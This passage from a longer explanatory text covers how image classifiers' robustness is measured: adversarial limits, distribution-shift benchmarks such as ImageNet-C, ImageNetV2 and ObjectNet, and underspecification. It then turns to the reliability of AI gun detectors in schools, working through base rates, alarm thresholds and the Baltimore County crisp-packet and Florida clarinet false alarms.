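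A five-legged dog shows how this measure can fail. The extra leg in the earlier example is 10 pixels wide and 60 high. If drawing it changes each of its 1,800 colour values by 0.5, the length of the change is √(1,800 × 0.5²) = 21.2. Brightening the original photograph by adding 0.06 to all 150,528 values produces a change of length √(150,528 × 0.06²) = 23.3. By this measure, the brighter photograph is further from the original than the one with five legs, although only the extra leg changes the correct number of legs.

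No single limit on the length of a change works for a program that has to count the legs. If the program must keep its answer under every change up to 24, it will miscount the five-legged dog. A limit of 21 allows it to count the extra leg, but no longer guarantees the right count for the brighter photograph. Tramèr and colleagues call this a trade-off between too much sensitivity, in which the label changes when it shouldn't, and the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues had described.

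They prove that finding a better measure of distance, which would solve the problem, is as hard as the original task. Suppose a measure always put a picture closer to others with the same correct label than to any with a different one. A program could then label any new photograph correctly by finding the nearest labelled example, so anyone who built such a measure would already have a perfect classifier.

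Tramèr and colleagues tested the trade-off on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only vision task on which researchers had achieved strong robustness. They altered digits within a set limit so that people would read a different number, then asked 40 people to label the results. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people chose the same new digit. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.4, an automatic method succeeded for 37 of 100 digits. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand under the same limit and succeeded with 88% of them.

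The classifiers should have changed their answers when people did. On the automatically altered digits that people now read differently, an ordinary network gave the new answer 51% of the time. Five robust classifiers gave it between 8% and 27% of the time, although the alterations went beyond what some of them were meant to withstand. All the classifiers had agreed with people on 99% of the unaltered digits, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown no difference between them.

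One classifier came with a proof that it would label at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, including those that people still read as before, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the labels people gave the altered digits only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The proof is correct, but it defines the right answer as the original label, even when the change has turned a 3 into a 5.

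A change of 0.4 is very large, equal to 102 of the 255 steps. The leaderboard's limits for photographs are 8/255 and 4/255, so a permitted change is less likely to alter what people see. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and other work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. They expected the trade-off to appear with photographs once models became robust to larger changes.

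Staying below those sizes may not fully avoid the problem. Even networks trained to withstand changes of less than 0.1 to a digit were worse than an ordinary network at detecting the larger changes that turned it into another digit. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data helped, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

### What a perfect look-alike score implies

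A classifier that labels all sixteen pictures in Zack's grid correctly could still have a robust accuracy anywhere from 0% to 100% on those pictures. In the simple classifier above, robust accuracy depends on how far the correct label leads, which the look-alike score doesn't measure.

| Lead of the correct label on every picture | Look-alike score | Robust accuracy at 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 8/255 |
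|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 of 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 16 of 16 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16 of 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Testing more pictures wouldn't help. A perfect score on 3,000 pictures would put the error rate on similar unaltered pictures below about 0.1%, but all three classifiers in the table could achieve that score. An imperfect score is slightly more informative, because a classifier that gets 14 of the 16 pictures right can't have a robust accuracy above 87.5% on those 16.

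A classifier that can separate look-alikes can still be vulnerable to a small change in every colour value. Photos of a muffin and a Chihuahua look similar to the eye, but their crumbs, hairs and shadows fall in different places, so thousands of colour values differ by far more than 8/255. The classifier can use those large differences to tell the two apart.

The two properties are harder to keep apart when a classifier already has high robust accuracy. Such a classifier ignores many changes that people can't see, so one might expect it to divide up pictures as people do and to cope well with look-alikes. Reznik and colleagues cite some evidence for this from an earlier experiment with simpler pictures, in which people tended to agree with a robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

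They tested the idea with four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and eight labels, including "golden retriever", "lion" and "race car". For each pair of classifiers, a program searched an image generator's inputs for pictures that one classifier would label, say, "lion" and the other "golden retriever", both with high confidence. These pictures don't fit any column of the table at the start of this section. A program calculated them, but it made new pictures instead of small changes to a photograph, and it searched against two models at once. Sixty people then made the same forced choice, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

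The classifiers agreed with individual people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. Much of the classifiers' result follows from how the pictures were selected, as with ImageNet-A. The two classifiers gave opposite answers on every picture, so each person had to agree with exactly one of them, and the average for the pair had to be about 50%. People could still have agreed with one classifier 80% of the time and the other 20%, but the experiment found that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others.

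Results from models that weren't used to make the pictures avoid this problem. Seventeen other robust classifiers from RobustBench agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The classifiers had learned some of what people use to tell a lion from a retriever, but they fell 14 points short on pictures that people mostly agreed about.

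The pictures came from a program that searched for disagreement, so the shortfall is probably smaller on ordinary photographs of lions and retrievers. ImageNet-A provides a check with real photographs. An adversarially trained network scored 1.68% on it, slightly below the newly trained ResNet-50's 2.17%, so training to withstand small changes had not helped the network recognize, for example, a dragonfly in an unusual setting.

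## Robustness when the pictures come from a new source

A network that withstands small calculated changes to an image may still miss a dragonfly in an unusual setting. Whether a system is robust depends on the kind of change, the measure of performance and the loss that someone will tolerate. A tester can check a claim of robustness only if it specifies all three, as "This classifier loses at most five points of accuracy in light fog" does.

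Suppose a muffin classifier is right about 95% of clear photographs taken from the side with one model of phone. These figures are invented:

| Change | Accuracy | Loss | Robust, if the user tolerates a loss of 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 93% | 2 points | Yes |
| A new camera | 88% | 7 points | No |
| A view from below | 60% | 35 points | No |

A user who can accept a loss of ten points would call the same classifier robust to the new camera as well. A useful claim of robustness states both a maximum loss and a minimum accuracy, because a program that always answers "muffin" loses no accuracy in fog.

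A classifier's robustness score also depends on the measure used. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) distinguishes average performance across changes that occur in ordinary life from robust accuracy, which measures performance under the worst small change. If a classifier recognises a muffin in four out of five equally common kinds of fog, it scores 80% for that muffin on average and 0% in the worst case.

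Distribution shift is a difference between the pictures a model was trained on and those it is given later. Fog, a new camera or an odd viewpoint can cause it. Researchers can also create it by altering old pictures or collecting new ones, as they did for ImageNet with three test sets from 2019. The results for classifiers of that time are now out of date, but the methods are still useful.

### Fog, blur and snow made by a program

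Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test pictures, including camera noise, blur, snow, fog, low contrast and pixelation. Each kind has five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered versions of the test set. The fog differs from picture to picture, so a network can't learn one pattern and subtract it. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked other researchers not to train networks on these corruptions, because they wanted to test how a network performs on changes that weren't in its training.

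*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives accuracies at the highest severity for ResNet-50 and for BiT, a larger network first trained on about 300 million pictures.

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 55.5% |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 51.5% |
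| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 46.2% |

A single average would hide most of this variation. ResNet-50 kept four fifths of its accuracy when the brightness changed, but about an eighth when the contrast changed. BiT lost less accuracy than ResNet-50 under every corruption in the table, but still lost 40 points under the worst one.

Progress on ordinary photographs carried over only partly to corrupted ones. On unaltered photographs, ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet, a network several years older, but on corrupted ones its error rate was only 23% lower, averaged over the 15 kinds of corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that networks had become more accurate, but that their robustness relative to their accuracy on unaltered photographs had hardly changed.

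### New photographs of the same things

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure that had produced ImageNet's test set and collected 10,000 new, unaltered photographs, now known as ImageNetV2. They searched the same website, Flickr, for pictures from a similar period. Paid online workers then selected the pictures that showed a given object from grids of 48 candidates, following instructions close to the original ones.

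Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new pictures. The best network went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%.

Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. This is evidence against the idea that researchers had spent years tuning their networks to the old test pictures, because the newest networks should then have gained least on the new ones. Recht and colleagues think it more likely that the new photographs were slightly harder. To show how little it takes to make a test harder, they drew three test sets from the same pool of candidates, using the share of workers who had selected each photograph.

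| Rule for choosing photographs | Average share of workers who selected them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected it | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected for each label | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one website, yet accuracy varied by 14 points depending on which set was used. That is about the gap between the weakest and strongest networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few others of similar accuracy. The maker of a look-alike test has even more freedom in choosing pictures, because no procedure fixes how tightly to crop a Chihuahua or which muffins to leave out.

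The third test set, ObjectNet, makes a larger change. Photographs posted online tend to show things in their usual places and from their usual side. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues collected photographs with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so that a classifier couldn't rely on a chair being upright or a teapot being in a kitchen. Performance dropped by 40–45%, according to the abstract of *ObjectNet*. The comparison with ImageNet uses the 113 kinds of object that the two collections share, which account for 18,574 of ObjectNet's pictures (*Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, 2022).

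Clutter, as well as odd angles, may explain some of the drop. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) points out that an ImageNet picture often shows one object in close-up, while ObjectNet's scenes contain several, so a network may have failed because it named the wrong one. People evidently coped with the clutter, since Mayo and colleagues later found that the two collections were about equally hard for people.

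### How well one test predicts another

Although every network lost accuracy on ImageNetV2, the ranking of the networks hardly changed. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern elsewhere, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar pictures against its accuracy on shifted pictures, and the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line.

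The table gives R² for some of these lines. R² is 1 if every model lies on the line and 0 if the line explains none of the differences between models.

| Shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Artificial fog on CIFAR-10 | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite pictures from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| New wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
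| New wildlife cameras, models trained only on wildlife pictures | 63 | 0.536 |

This is the best evidence that a score on one test can predict a score on another. Simple methods from before deep learning often fall on the line too, so it isn't specific to one type of network. Changing a model's size, the length of its training or the number of training pictures from the same source usually moves it along the line rather than off it. The satellite and wildlife pictures also come from real uses. Someone choosing a classifier for next year's satellite pictures would do well to pick the one that scores best on this year's.

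Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise, though they warn against taking it for the true explanation. Give each network a skill *s* and each picture a difficulty, and let the chance of a correct answer depend only on the difference between the two. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network's accuracy is

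Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose σ is 1 and the new pictures raise μ from 0 to 0.5. A network with skill 1 falls from 76% to 64%, and one with skill 2 from 92% to 86%. The better network stays ahead and loses less. (The line is straight on a scale that stretches the differences near 0% and 100%, which is how Miller and colleagues drew their plots.)

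Models can lose a lot of accuracy on a new source even when R² is high. The line for the rebuilt ImageNet test set fits almost perfectly, yet every model scores well below its old score. Nobody can know where the line lies for a new source until some models have been tested on it. The satellite company can therefore use scores on familiar pictures to choose between classifiers, but not to judge whether the chosen one will be good enough.

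### Robust, or simply more accurate

The line also shows why accuracy on shifted pictures alone is a poor measure of robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares two hypothetical models, one whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted pictures, even though it loses 14 points and the first loses only 5.

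Their solution is to compare each model with what the line predicts for it. If acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one, and β(acc₁) the prediction, then

effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁).

Recht and colleagues' rough formula for ImageNetV2 is 1.11 × acc₁ − 20.2. It predicts 68.6% for the first imagined model, whose effective robustness is therefore +6.4 points. It predicts 79.7% for the second, which gets −3.7. (The second figure stretches the formula beyond the networks that Recht and colleagues tested, the best of which scored 83%.)

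Taori and colleagues measured 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Most methods meant to make models robust had little or no effect on photographs from a new source. Training on much more varied data was the main exception, and its benefit was small. On ImageNetV2, the best such model lost 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, compared with the 8.6 expected from the trend among standard models.

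A positive score can also mislead. On one of the two collections of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but comparable ResNet-50 models without that training were on average 8.5 points more accurate on the same frames. The adversarially trained models had lost so much accuracy on the starting frames that the line predicted very low accuracy for them on the neighbouring ones. Taori and colleagues therefore also ask for relative robustness, the change in acc₂ that the method itself causes.

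Robustness to one kind of change was a poor predictor of robustness to another. A network that handles computer-generated snow may do no better on photographs from a new source. Resistance to such artificial corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and resistance to adversarial attacks had a correlation of −0.05.

ImageNet-A consists of photographs selected because ResNet-50 got them wrong, and scores on it don't rise in a straight line with ImageNet accuracy. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while for more accurate models each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The way people choose a test's pictures can therefore change how its scores relate to ordinary accuracy.

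### Where the line fails

Even artificial corruptions don't all behave like fog. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to each pixel independently, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same patterns of variation as the photographs.

Their most serious exception was Camelyon17, a collection of pictures in which a model must detect cancer in small pieces of tissue. The new pictures come from a hospital that supplied none of the training pictures, and hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Models that were 95% accurate on familiar pictures scored from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on pictures from the new hospital.

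A model that scores higher than another on the old pictures can even score lower on the new ones. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) explains this with backgrounds that go with one label in the training pictures and another label later. Suppose most of the muffins in the old pictures are on plates and most of the Chihuahuas are on grass, so a model that uses only the background labels 95% of those pictures correctly. In new pictures from a picnic, it labels only 20% correctly. A model that uses only the object labels 90% correctly in both sets.

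| How often the classifier goes by the background | Old pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 90% |
| Half the time | 92.5% | 55% |
| Always | 95% | 20% |

Anyone who chose a classifier by its old score would pick the worst one for the picnic. The single "skill" in Recht and colleagues' formula can't describe these three classifiers, because what raises their scores on the old pictures lowers them on the new ones.

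Teney and colleagues found such reversals with real data. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each many times, for one to ten passes through the training pictures. Within nearly every network, the versions that were more accurate at the old hospitals tended to be less accurate at the new one. The pattern was easy to overlook because the differences at the old hospitals were small, but it became obvious when the researchers trained sets of classifiers to rely on different features.

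Teney and colleagues also showed how earlier studies could have missed the reversal. When they kept only the versions with ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, it disappeared. They found it to varying degrees in four of five further datasets. A straight line in one study therefore can't be assumed to hold for a new source in another. These results don't show that reversals are typical, because the team looked for them in datasets that researchers use because the shifts are difficult.

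Wrong labels can produce the same effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite pictures in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the object. With correct labels, accuracy on familiar and on shifted pictures rose together. The researchers then corrupted each label with a probability of 50% and trained networks until they had memorised all the labels, including the wrong ones. Of these networks, those that were more accurate on familiar pictures tended to be less accurate on shifted ones. When the researchers stopped training before the networks had memorised all the labels, the relation stayed positive but was weaker.

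In a simplified version of the experiment with wrong labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on data like the training set but lowered it on shifted data.

Some labels taken from search terms, like those of the dog-and-food pictures on Hugging Face, will be wrong, but hardly half of them. In a related experiment with coloured digits, the relation stayed positive when few labels were wrong and reversed only when more were. Sanyal and colleagues have shown that the relation can reverse under conditions they created, but it is still unclear how often this happens in practice.

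### Equal scores, unequal networks

The line compares models that differ a lot in accuracy. It is much less help in choosing between models with the same score.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines random choices in training such as the starting weights. On the ordinary test, the networks averaged about 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated pictures, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one network in 40 would score below 15% on these pictures, and about one in 40 would score above 24%. The tiny differences on the ordinary test didn't reliably predict which networks would score that low or that high.

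The researchers call this underspecification. Many different networks can fit the training pictures and do equally well on the test, so the pictures and test together don't determine which network training produces. One may rely on outlines and another on fine detail that pixelation destroys, and the ordinary score doesn't distinguish them.

The spread was smaller on ObjectNet, where the 50 networks averaged 25.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Still, two of these networks disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet's pictures, compared with 25% of the ImageNet pictures that show the same kinds of object. Many of the disagreements on ObjectNet will be between two wrong answers, since each network misclassified about three in four of its pictures.

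A new type of camera had a similar effect in medicine. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only a random choice in training. The versions' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used for the training pictures than on the standard test. Only 287 photographs came from the new camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample didn't account for the difference. A hospital that bought one version because of its standard test results couldn't have known how well it would work with the new camera.

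### Vision-language models in bad conditions

The classifiers in these studies learned from one collection with a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models learn from far more varied pictures. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes these models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data includes many blurred and badly lit pictures. Its tests therefore concentrate on noise, blur and snow, which affect the models more.

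*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests a wider range of changes at low, medium and high severity. Its main finding is that the models are highly sensitive to spatial changes and to resampling, which means recalculating a picture at a different size or resolution. This doesn't necessarily contradict the milder 2025 finding, because the two studies concern different changes, and robustness can only be judged for a specific change. Resampling is also common in look-alike tests, since people share the grids as screenshots and the systems shrink them again.

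A model's answers can look more robust than the processing behind them. *Response Wide Shut?* reports that some of the information a model extracts from a picture never reaches its answer, and neither does some of the damage from corrupting the picture.

Accuracy can also rise when the pictures get worse. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions under 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, and found that mild corruption sometimes improved the score. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a slight blur turns five right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right. Accuracy rises to 73%, although the blur has changed at least 13 answers. A tester who looked only at the total would conclude that the model had withstood the blur.

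Sui and colleagues therefore track answers that were right before the images were corrupted separately from those that were wrong. They also check how the model divides its probability among the options, since an answer can stay the same while its probability drops from, say, 95% to 40%. They chose questions whose answers respond to corruption, so their test is better for studying how a model's responses change than for estimating how often this happens with ordinary pictures.

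### Look-alike scores and new sources

None of these studies correlates look-alike scores with accuracy under distribution shift. ImageNet-A comes closest, but its photographs were not chosen for resemblance. Look-alike scores might follow a straight line like ImageNetV2's, a bent one like ImageNet-A's, or no line.

Someone could check whether look-alike scores predict accuracy on pictures from a new source by giving a few dozen models both a look-alike test and labelled pictures from that source. The look-alike test would need more than Zack's sixteen thumbnails, because with so few, chance would obscure any real relation between the two scores. It would also have to be hard enough for the models' scores to differ. If they all score 100%, the test can't predict which will do better with a new camera.

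The study would also need each model's ordinary accuracy. Better models probably do better on both look-alikes and pictures from a new source, which would produce a correlation even if resemblance had nothing to do with it. Comparing look-alike scores with effective robustness would show whether telling muffins from Chihuahuas predicts anything that ordinary accuracy doesn't.

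## Reliability of a system in use

Even if a look-alike score predicted accuracy on pictures from a new source, a buyer would need to know more to judge a system's reliability. A school that installs software to spot guns in its security camera footage also needs to know how often the software will raise an alarm, how many alarms will be false, and what people will do when they receive one.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework takes its definition of reliability from a 2022 international standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723, under which a reliable item can "perform as required, without failure" for a given time and under given conditions. It defines validation as providing objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use.

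ISO/IEC 22989, also from 2022, defines reliability less specifically, as a "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", as the Bureau of Indian Standards quotes it in its own draft standard. The definition doesn't mention time or conditions, so a tester has less to check.

Both definitions leave open what counts as a failure. Another document from the Bureau of Indian Standards treats reliability as failure-free operation over a period, and says that assessing it doesn't settle whether an output is correct, safe or robust. In that sense, a gun detector that ran all year without crashing could be reliable even if it mistook clarinets for rifles. But if the school's requirements limit false alarms, those mistakes count against the detector's reliability.

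Zack's grid supplies very little of what a claim of reliability has to state.

| What the claim has to state | Muffin grid | Gun detector in a school |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | Sixteen close-ups that a person chose and framed | Thousands of cameras, in all kinds of light, with hands and bodies in the way |
| Duration | One sitting | Every day for the length of a contract |
| Threshold for acting | None, because the highest score wins | A score above which an alert goes out |
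| Cost of each error | None | An undetected gun, or police pointing guns at a student |
| People and procedures | None | Reviewers, school staff and police |

People and procedures can decide the outcome even with a much simpler detector. Education Week (2026) reports that a Dallas student walked through a school's metal detectors in April 2024 and shot a classmate later that day. The school police blamed "human error". A year later, a student at the same school let a classmate in through a locked side door, and that classmate shot and wounded four people. A more accurate detector at the main entrance would not have prevented the second shooting.

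### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a detector flags 99% of guns and 0.1% of harmless objects (its false-alarm rate). In a test with 1,000 guns and 1,000 harmless objects, it would raise 990 true alarms and 1 false alarm, so 99.9% of its alarms would be correct.

Guns are much rarer in a school than in this test. Suppose one object in a million is a gun and the cameras record 100,000 objects a day. A gun appears about once every ten days, and the detector almost always flags it. But the detector also flags 0.1% of the harmless objects, or about 100 a day. In ten days, the staff receive about one true alarm and 1,000 false ones.

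The difference comes from the base rate, which is how often the thing looked for occurs among all the cases seen. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of guns that the detector flags and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The table applies this formula to the same detector at different base rates.

| Objects that are guns | Alarms that are right |
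|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

At the lowest base rate, half the alarms would be correct only if the detector flagged no more than about one harmless object in a million. By the rule of three, a tester would need to run it on about three million harmless objects without a false alarm to show that its false-alarm rate was that low.

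A look-alike test can't supply the false-alarm rate for this formula, because it contains only the most confusing objects. Suppose a detector flags 10 of 100 harmless objects chosen for their resemblance to guns. If one object in 1,000 at the school looks as much like a gun as those do, and the detector never flags the rest, its overall false-alarm rate is 0.01%, or ten false alarms a day. If one object in 50 does, there are 200 a day. The test result is the same in both cases, so the buyer also has to find out how common the look-alikes are.

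Base rates matter in the same way for detectors that don't use camera pictures. Baltimore City's school district has scanners from Evolv at the entrances of 27 high schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that the scanners process 14,000 entries each morning and raise alerts for roughly 30% of them. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, nearly all for things such as laptops, cans and drink containers. The school system said the scanners had detected no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one.

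An official said the scanners seemed to be serving as a deterrent. The figures can't confirm this, because the scanners would also have found nothing if they had missed every weapon. Staff can count false alarms by opening the bags that set off an alert, but they can't count missed weapons because nobody opens the other bags.

### Where to set the threshold

A detector gives each object a score, and someone must choose the score above which it raises an alarm. Raising this threshold means the detector gives fewer false alarms but misses more guns. The next table continues the example, with 100,000 objects a day and about 36.5 guns a year. The rates at each threshold are invented.

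| Alarm if the score is above | Guns flagged | Harmless objects flagged | Guns missed per year | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 36,500 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.01% | 3.7 | 3,650 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.001% | 14.6 | 365 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% avoids 10,000 false alarms for every additional gun missed, while raising it from 80% to 95% avoids only 300. A school that considers a missed gun as bad as 1,000 false alarms should therefore choose 80%, and one that considers it as bad as 100,000 should choose 50%.

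How many false alarms a school should accept to find one more gun depends on what happens after each alarm. If a reviewer dismisses each one in ten seconds, 10,000 of them take 28 hours of work, which most schools would accept. If every false alarm brought armed police, even 365 a year would be intolerable.

Omnilert, the company whose software flagged the crisp packet in Baltimore County, told WMAR-2 News that its system sends human reviewers anything that could be a firearm because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome" (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*). That policy is reasonable only if the people who receive the alarms can stop the false ones.

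### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

Omnilert's software searches the footage of existing security cameras for objects that look like guns. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the software scores possible weapons, Omnilert's staff look at those that score above a set threshold, and school officials decide whether to involve the police. Baltimore County's school district, which is separate from Baltimore City's, introduced the system in 2023.

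On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, who was 16, sat outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, waiting for a ride home. He had a bag of Doritos, a brand of crisps. The software flagged what he was holding as a possible gun, with a confidence of 90% according to the lawsuit that he and three other students filed in November 2026. A court has not yet ruled on the allegations. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* summarises the complaint, and The Baltimore Banner gives the school officials' timeline. Together they produce this sequence:

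| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | After its own staff approve the image, Omnilert sends the alert to the school system and the police |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Three officials, one of them a police sergeant, review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 p.m. | Police dispatch officers, according to the complaint |
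| 7:23 p.m. | Officers arrive |

According to the complaint, many of the officers had drawn their guns. They made the four teenagers kneel, then handcuffed and searched them, but found no gun.

Human reviewers had therefore passed on the mistake and then corrected it before the police set out. The complaint says the three officials recognised a bag of crisps. The system sent a cancellation notice, but the principal had opened the original alert on a phone, followed its link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and found that zooming in could cause someone to overlook the cancellation. The principal noticed it only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking with the police, according to the principal's account to investigators, reported by The Baltimore Banner.

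The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers near his hip, and not to the bag alone, as the usual account has it. Matthews adds that the object's reflective properties played a part. Omnilert's spokesperson likewise blamed how the bag was lit and other problems with the image. When police showed Allen the image, he disagreed that it looked like a gun.

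A look-alike test made of photographs of crisp packets and pistols might well have missed this problem, because a packet on a table looks little like a pistol. The hand, the light and the camera's view created the resemblance, much as the tight crop creates most of the resemblance between a Chihuahua and a muffin. To find the problem, a tester would have had to film people holding many ordinary objects in many ways, with cameras like the school's.

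Whether the system failed depends on what counts as part of it. Omnilert said at the time that it had "operated as designed", because it had detected a possible threat and sent it to people for review. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling* reports that the district's superintendent agreed. That description is fair if the system was meant to pass possible guns to reviewers. But if it was meant to bring police to armed people and not to unarmed ones, the software, the alerts and the staff failed together. After the students sued, Omnilert apologised for their fear and said that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled.

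The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts. Fifteen people had received this one, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The inspector general also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that executive staff and the police train twice a year. Investigators couldn't verify that administrators had attended the original training, because nobody produced attendance logs.

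The report found no racial bias in the software. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believed that bias had played a part. He also questioned whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the students had been white, which an examination of the software can't determine.

### A clarinet in Florida

Seven weeks later, on 9 December 2025, a detector from a different company, ZeroEyes, flagged a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. ZeroEyes trains its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm. According to Jacobs's *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, the company's analysts must confirm each detection before anyone notifies the school or the police, but this alert passed their review.

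The alert described a man in camouflage holding a suspected weapon like a shouldered rifle. The school went into lockdown. Zalaznick recounts in *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* that a police officer searched classrooms but could neither find the man nor hear any commotion. Dispatchers then looked at the image more closely and told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument, and the man in the alert turned out to be a pupil.

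WKMG News 6 obtained the police report for *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), which helps explain the mistake. A clarinet is long, dark and narrow, and the boy was wearing camouflage and holding it up like a rifle. An analyst who saw only a still image had more reason to suspect a gun than if the boy had carried it under his arm. The principal told parents that there had been no threat and asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon.

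The school district, which pays $250,000 for the service, called the system an effective deterrent, but officials declined to say whether it had ever stopped a real threat. Jacobs also notes that ZeroEyes has published little about its accuracy or false alarms. The single clarinet case shows that such a mistake is possible, but calculating an error rate would also require the number of harmless instruments that the cameras recorded without triggering a false alarm.

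### When the gun is out of view

The news in 2026 has mostly been about the consequences of earlier failures, including a missed gun. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a classmate, wounded another and then killed himself. Omnilert's software was running at the school but raised no alarm before the shooting. A wounded student sued the company and its installer in 2026, as Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports.

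Omnilert says the gun never came into view of a camera running the detector, so the software did not fail to recognise it. If so, no picture test could have revealed the problem, because such a test always gives the software a picture to classify. Under NIST's definition, the given conditions would have to include where the cameras are and how likely an attacker is to show the gun to one of them in time.

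There may be very little time. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that the attacker fired ten shots within 17 seconds. The officials who correctly cancelled the Kenwood alert took up to two minutes. Undark also found little or no empirical evidence that AI systems had prevented shootings in places such as schools. A detector might still help police arrive sooner, but that is a different requirement and needs its own evidence.

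### What a score of 90% means

The 90% in the students' complaint is a probability only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. If a calibrated detector rates 1,000 objects as 90% likely to be guns, about 900 of them are guns.

Calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. In the invented school, a program that gave every object a one-in-a-million probability of being a gun would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't distinguish a gun from a clarinet.

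A detector can also be calibrated on a test and far too confident in a school. Suppose that, on a test with equal numbers of guns and harmless objects, 90% of the objects with a score of 90% are guns. The odds are 9 to 1. In the school, the odds before looking at the picture are about 1 to a million instead of 1 to 1, so the same score now gives

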